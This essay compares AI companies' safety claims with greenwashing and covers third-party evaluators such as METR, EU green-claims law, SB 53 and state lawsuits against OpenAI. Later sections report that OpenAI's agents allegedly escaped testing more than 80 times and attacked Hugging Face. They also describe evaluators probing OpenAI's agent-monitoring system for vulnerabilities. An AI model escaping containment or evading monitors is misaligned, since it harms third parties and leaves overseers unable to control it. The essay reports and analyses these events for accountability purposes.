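Both arrangements are clearly better on payment than Gujarat's old system, but some evaluators' arrangements are not. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better.

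AI companies also choose who checks their claims. An evaluator that takes no fee can still lose its access, and without access it has no assessment to publish. METR acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The comparison with bank examiners fails here because a bank can't dismiss its examiners.

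Gyges also objects to personal ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff are socially close to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts people from the labs. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. During the Anthropic assessment, one METR team member received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. Disclosing such conflicts is better than hiding them, but assigning auditors at random, as in Gujarat, would have dealt with the problem more thoroughly.

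### How METR corrected Anthropic's account

Gyges wrote in September. On 5 November METR published two documents that count against the suspicion that it would go easy on its host.

How far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research is a safety question because people may lose track of systems that improve very quickly. In an August risk report, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version's central estimate was just under two, and that Anthropic thought this figure more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added in the private version that a speed-up of more than two was plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators.

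METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but METR found it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR also suggested that "roughly two" would have been a more informative description than "less than two".

The difference between 1.97 and "not yet 2" is tiny, but the public report left out the doubt, and nobody could have discovered that from the public report alone. This is misleading by omission, the kind of greenwashing that outsiders find hardest to catch, and METR caught it by comparing the two versions. In May, METR (2026) had also judged that the same section of Anthropic's earlier report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise the public text.

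METR's own estimate is much less precise than a measurement of a chimney's emissions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks at around twice its rate between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The benchmark analysis behind the estimate gave 1.9, but other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

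Readers can't judge the estimate either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. The narrow categories announced in October did not limit these redactions. METR had started work in August, and for this assessment Anthropic could remove any non-public information.

A British parliamentary committee asked for the full report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that commercial secrecy was a reason not to publish the material but no reason to refuse to share it with a committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December. His proposal would add a safeguard that the Gujarat experiment had and both companies lack, a second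 party able to check the verifier's work. It would also keep Anthropic's secrets from its competitors, which answers the main argument for the redactions.

### Why an AI company is harder to audit than a factory

In Gujarat a regulator backed the audits, and a team that doubted a reading could put its own probe in the chimney. But evaluators of AI companies see only what the company agrees to show them. OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access, though Transluce will publish the requests and any refusals. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who complains that none of the four evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. She says employees tell evaluators what they are missing.

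The terms also vary between reviews. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, covers another part of the August report. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version, and Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. This reflects well on Anthropic, but readers had to rely on its good conduct.

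Models also change faster than evaluators can report on them. METR published its verdict on the models of 15 July almost four months later, by which time a company may have replaced them. Evaluators can reduce this problem by stating which version they examined and when, and by checking again after a major update. If a company then keeps quoting the old result for a new model, anyone can see that the claim is out of date.

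The lack of an agreed safety threshold is harder to overcome. The Gujarat auditors could lie about whether a plant exceeded the limit of 150 milligrams, but the limit itself was settled. No such number exists for the chance that a model deceives its developers. OpenAI told NPR that there are not yet any standards even for how embedded evaluations should work. Transluce will describe its working conditions according to AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. This will help readers judge how free the evaluators were, but AEF-1 doesn't define how safe a model has to be.

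### What an auditor can check now

These obstacles are much smaller for process claims, which an auditor can check without determining how dangerous a model is. A developer that has published a frontier AI framework has set the standard for its own audit. For example, if a test result crossed a threshold, the auditor can use records and interviews to verify whether the company applied the safeguard it had named, much as in a financial audit.

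Some third-party verification has begun. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks probing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found vulnerabilities in it. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected the live system, but METR has not verified this. "We monitor our agents" is a process claim, and the exercise showed more than a certificate would have, because the evaluators tried to get past the monitoring instead of just confirming that it existed.

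A company can still write an undemanding framework, follow it perfectly and advertise that it passed an audit. The auditor can at least publish the standard with the verdict, so readers can see how little the company had to do. Thresholds that depend on rough measurements will cause disputes, as Anthropic's factor of two did.

Other questions about process have numerical answers. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. For a critic of safetywashing, this is close to comparing what Chevron spent on protecting butterflies with what it spent on advertising that work. The split could in principle be compared across companies if they defined safety work the same way. Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion, and METR had no power to require it.

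## Penalties for misleading claims and what they leave untouched

Public authorities have powers that METR lacks. A court can order a company to hand over records, and a consumer protection agency can punish a claim the company can't support. Regulators use these powers against misleading green claims, and the European Union recently gave them much stricter rules to enforce.

### The EU's rules on green claims

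The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/825* (2024), known as the Empowering Consumers Directive, has applied since 27 September 2026. *New EU Anti-Greenwashing Rules Enter into Force* (Segal, 2026) reports that when the European Commission proposed the directive, studies suggested that more than half of green claims in the EU were vague or misleading and that 40% had no supporting evidence.

A company may now call a product "green" or "eco-friendly" only if it can show "recognised excellent environmental performance", such as an EU Ecolabel or the top class on an official energy label. That recognition must be relevant to the claim, so a company can't use an Ecolabel to justify the word "biodegradable" if the label's criteria for that product don't cover biodegradability. It also can't call a product "sustainable" or "responsible" on environmental grounds alone, because those words also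 suggest good treatment of people.

A company with no such award can still make a specific claim. "Climate-friendly packaging" is generic, but the company may say that all the energy used to make the packaging came from renewable sources, if that is true. The details must appear clearly in the same advertisement or on the same package, so an explanation on the company's website is not enough.

The directive bans any claim that a product is "climate neutral" based on the seller's purchase of carbon credits. Most credits have not represented real emissions reductions, but the ban would apply even if they all had. The EU reasons that reducing emissions elsewhere is not equivalent to reducing the product's own emissions. Companies may still advertise their spending on credits if they do so honestly.

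Promises about the future, such as "net zero by 2040", need a detailed, realistic public plan with measurable targets, dates and resources. An independent expert must check progress regularly, and consumers must be able to see the findings. According to the law firm Linklaters, the official guidance sets no fixed interval for these checks, and how often they happen should depend on the nature of the promise.

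Fines could amount to 4% of the product's revenue in the country concerned, according to Clancy (2026), in *What to know about the EU's updated anti-greenwashing law*. A company might also have to run advertisements admitting to greenwashing.

Companies now need evidence for their claims, but the EU hasn't settled what evidence is good enough. It had planned a second law, the Green Claims Directive, on how to support claims, but Segal reports that it effectively paused that law in 2025 over concerns about small businesses and has not returned to it. Gros (2026) writes in *Brussels has a one-legged plan to fight greenwashing* that this leaves companies with "no clear way" to prove their claims are true. For example, a cosmetics firm needs evidence before it says that its sunscreen doesn't damage coral reefs, but there is no common EU method for deciding which tests to run.

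The EU is enforcing a ban on vague green claims without a universal way to prove good ones. This weakens the argument that rules on AI claims must wait until there is a unit for measuring safety.

### What the rules would do to "safe AI"

Some claims about AI already fall under EU consumer law. Sellers must not mislead consumers about a product's characteristics, including its risks and test results, so a company that invented a safety score for its chatbot could already be breaking the law. The directive added social characteristics to those covered. According to its introduction, these can include equal treatment and ethical commitments.

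The stricter ban on generic claims covers only environmental claims. If the EU extended it to AI, a developer could advertise "safe AI" without explaining it only if an official scheme recognised the product's safety performance as excellent, and no such scheme exists. A good result for bias alone wouldn't be enough, just as a good environmental record alone doesn't justify "responsible". The developer would have to drop the word or explain it in the same advertisement, for example by stating that the model complied with 80 of 500 dangerous requests in a named test. Few developers would want to advertise that result, but buyers would learn more from it than from "safe".

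The directive also stops sellers from presenting something the law requires of every competitor as a special feature of their product. Under a similar rule, a developer couldn't boast of publishing a safety framework if all its competitors had to publish one. But much ethics washing is aimed at legislators, and copying the directive would do little to stop it because the directive mainly covers marketing to consumers.

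A promise to pause would be harder to fit in. Suppose a developer advertises that it will stop if its models become too dangerous. To satisfy the EU's rule on future promises, its plan would have to specify at least:

- which test results would trigger a pause, and who decides whether they have occurred
- whether the company would stop training, internal use or only release
- how it would pay its staff and creditors in the meantime
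- what would have to happen before it resumed
- whether the promise depends on what competitors do

A net-zero pledge has a date, but nobody knows when a pause would be due, or whether one ever will be, so the plan's deadlines would have to apply to the steps around it, such as testing before each release and stopping within a week of a bad result. The independent expert would have to check each major model instead of reporting once a year.

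The expert could confirm that the company ran the tests and interpreted them correctly. But nobody could be sure the company would give up the revenue until the time came, and the company could rewrite the promise before then, as SB 53 lets developers do with their frameworks.

### A company that claimed "zero bias"

American regulators have acted against a narrow AI claim. In December 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, accused the facial recognition company IntelliVision of advertising software with "zero gender or racial bias" without the evidence to support it. The company also said it had trained the software on millions of faces, but the FTC said the original images showed about 100,000 people.

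IntelliVision settled with the FTC. The final order, from January 2025, requires the company to have reliable test results before it makes claims about its software's accuracy or how well the software works for different groups. The order imposed no fine, and because the case settled, no court ruled on the FTC's allegations.

The case depended on substantiation, the evidence a company must have for its public claims. The FTC didn't have to define fairness, or even prove that the software was biased, because a company that can't support its claim has already broken the rule. This approach suits AI because outsiders often can't show that a model is unsafe, but a company that calls its model safe should be able to explain why. The "zero bias" claim was also specific enough to test by comparing error rates for different groups.

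### California's ban and the first accusation

California's SB 53 requires developers to publish information and also bans some misleading claims. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the state's legislators, explains that developers may not make "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or about how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. The ban would not cover IntelliVision's claim, or an assurance to parents that a chatbot is safe for teenagers, because neither concerns catastrophic risk.

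Legislators weakened the bill to address opponents' concerns. They exempted statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances, removed a requirement for independent audits that would have begun in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any developer large enough to face the law's strictest requirements.

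The law took effect in January 2026, and the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made an accusation against OpenAI in February. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated as "high" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The group argued that this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

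Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI denied breaking the law. OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the framework required the safeguards only for models that combined high cyber risk with the ability to work alone for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it and relied on substitute tests and expert judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no finding against OpenAI appears to have followed.

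An auditor with OpenAI's records could establish which safeguards it used, but the dispute is about what OpenAI had promised in the framework it wrote. The good-faith exception also makes it easier for a company with an unclear framework to argue that it described its compliance honestly. Legislators could borrow a rule from contract law, where courts often interpret an unclear term against the party that wrote it. That rule would have given OpenAI a strong reason to fix the wording before the release.

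### The lawsuits against OpenAI

State attorneys general have since turned to older and broader laws. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) came first, on 1 June, and names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as well as the company. Eight states sued on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026) describes the Arkansas case. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* followed on 16 November. No court appears to have ruled yet on whether OpenAI misled anyone, so the states' claims in this table remain unproven.

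| | Florida | Arkansas | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main laws | Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, negligence, product liability, public nuisance | Deceptive Trade Practices Act, a children's online privacy law | Unfair Competition Law, public nuisance |
| Statements the state calls misleading | ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default"; advertisements that don't mention its mistakes | ChatGPT is safe and suitable for teenagers | OpenAI monitors its models robustly and tests them in secure environments |
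| What the state says is true | ChatGPT can lead teenagers to self-harm and addiction | OpenAI knew of serious risks, including encouragement of suicide | Agents escaped from testing, and OpenAI broke its own policies |
| Money | Up to $10,000 per wilful violation, plus damages | $10,000 per violation, twice that if it hurt an older or disabled person, plus refunds and damages | Civil penalties and any profits from the practices |
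| Court orders | No new models without independent safeguards; no minors on ChatGPT | No testing of the most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that the safeguards work | Changes to how OpenAI develops and tests models |

Florida added its request to halt new models in September, as Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, reports.

A fine of $10,000 is much smaller than SB 53's $1 million, but the total depends on how a court counts violations. If it counted each misled user separately, 100 users would bring the total to $1 million, and Florida says that millions of people there use ChatGPT. Florida also doesn't have to prove a deliberate lie, because its law treats a violation as wilful if the company should have known that its conduct was deceptive.

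OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri answered the eight states by pointing to ChatGPT's protections for different age groups. He complained that California "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also mentioned the stronger safeguards and the technical and independent reports that followed the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI may be right that its competitors have the same problem, but that doesn't show whether its own statements were accurate.

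Florida and Arkansas may end up arguing with OpenAI about how much harm makes a chatbot unsafe for teenagers. California can largely avoid that argument on its deception claims, because it compares OpenAI's safety assurances with the company's own policies and conduct. According to the complaint, OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. The state alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, learned of the attack on Hugging Face days later from Hugging Face, and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Most of these assurances are process claims, which a court can check against logs and messages without a universal measure of safety.

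California also says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The count doesn't show how serious the incidents were, but even a few would be evidence against a claim of constant oversight.

A lawsuit can also compel a company to hand over evidence that METR could only request. This may take a long legal fight, since California alleges that OpenAI has answered its subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages.

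### Whether penalties teach silence

Some companies respond to the threat of punishment by greenhushing, which means saying less about their environmental goals or results to avoid criticism or legal risk. It is hard to tell how common this is because these companies publish little that could be counted. The EU's rules could encourage greenhushing, since a firm that has made a small but real improvement may decide that proving it would cost more than the claim is worth.

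Little is lost if a company responds to penalties for misleading claims by dropping a slogan. The loss could be larger in AI, because outsiders learn a lot about the risks from what developers' staff write on blogs and say in interviews. After SB 53, a cautious lawyer might tell staff not to mention catastrophe at all.

The best answer is to require disclosure as well as punish false claims. The EU's ban covers only voluntary claims, so a company can't use it as an excuse to omit its emissions from a legally required report. SB 53's publication duties likewise apply even if a developer's lawyers are nervous about publishing. But the law can't make anyone give a frank interview, which is a good reason to keep the exception for honest statements even though it helps companies with unclear frameworks.

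Penalties might also encourage companies to be vague, and California lawmakers have more to learn from the EU on this problem. A green claim can be illegal under the directive because it is vague, whereas a vague framework may help a company defend itself under SB 53, as OpenAI's reply to the Midas Project suggests.

### Companies that advertise danger

Leaders of AI companies have warned that AI could wipe out humanity, while oil companies don't advertise that their products could do so. Greenwashing law deals with companies that make themselves look less harmful than they are, so it offers little guidance on such warnings.

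Florida is using OpenAI's own warnings against it. In its complaint, the state argues that the company and Altman knew ChatGPT could cause harm, which by their own account included human extinction, and released it anyway. In its September motion, the state added that OpenAI had publicly endorsed the kind of limits Florida was requesting.

Warnings that AI could threaten humanity may be sincere, but they may also be good for business, because they make the technology sound powerful enough to be worth investing in. SB 53 seems to cover exaggerated warnings too, since its ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk isn't limited to reassuring ones. But proving that someone didn't believe their own forecast would be very difficult.

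Having warned of extinction all along is a weak defence for a developer accused of misleading people about safety. A parent who reads that ChatGPT keeps teens safe by default learns nothing about the risk of self-harm from a speech about superintelligence.

However, Florida's tactic will lead companies to give fewer warnings if courts treat every warning as a confession. Courts could reduce this risk by giving most weight to warnings about a specific danger that the company later told customers it had dealt with.

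### Honest companies can still be dangerous

Laws against misleading consumers are a poor fit for victims whose complaint is about damage, not advertising, such as people living downstream from a factory. Hugging Face's complaint would be of this kind. If OpenAI had announced in advance that its agents sometimes escaped and that it didn't always notice, nobody could have accused it of safetywashing over its testing, but the agents could still have attacked Hugging Face.

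Truthful advertising doesn't limit what comes out of a chimney either. Honest audits reduced pollution in Gujarat because a regulator could act on them.

California therefore also accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance. This legal claim lets a state act against a danger to the public whether or not anyone lied about it. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta compared AI with cars and toys at a press conference, saying "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards".

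Judges who police conduct will have to measure safety, a problem that California mostly avoids by comparing statements with policies. Arkansas wants testing to stop until outside monitors confirm that the safeguards work. Monitors could try to break out of a test environment and see whether the alarms go off, but someone would have to decide how many failed attempts are enough. Arkansas also wants to ban models that can improve themselves until OpenAI can show that those models will act in line with human values. No existing test can show that, so a court that granted the request would be banning such models indefinitely.

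Congress could set national rules on conduct. Barmann reports that OpenAI and Anthropic support a comprehensive AI bill but that it has not passed. Meanwhile, judges in ten states may each have to decide which precautions are adequate.
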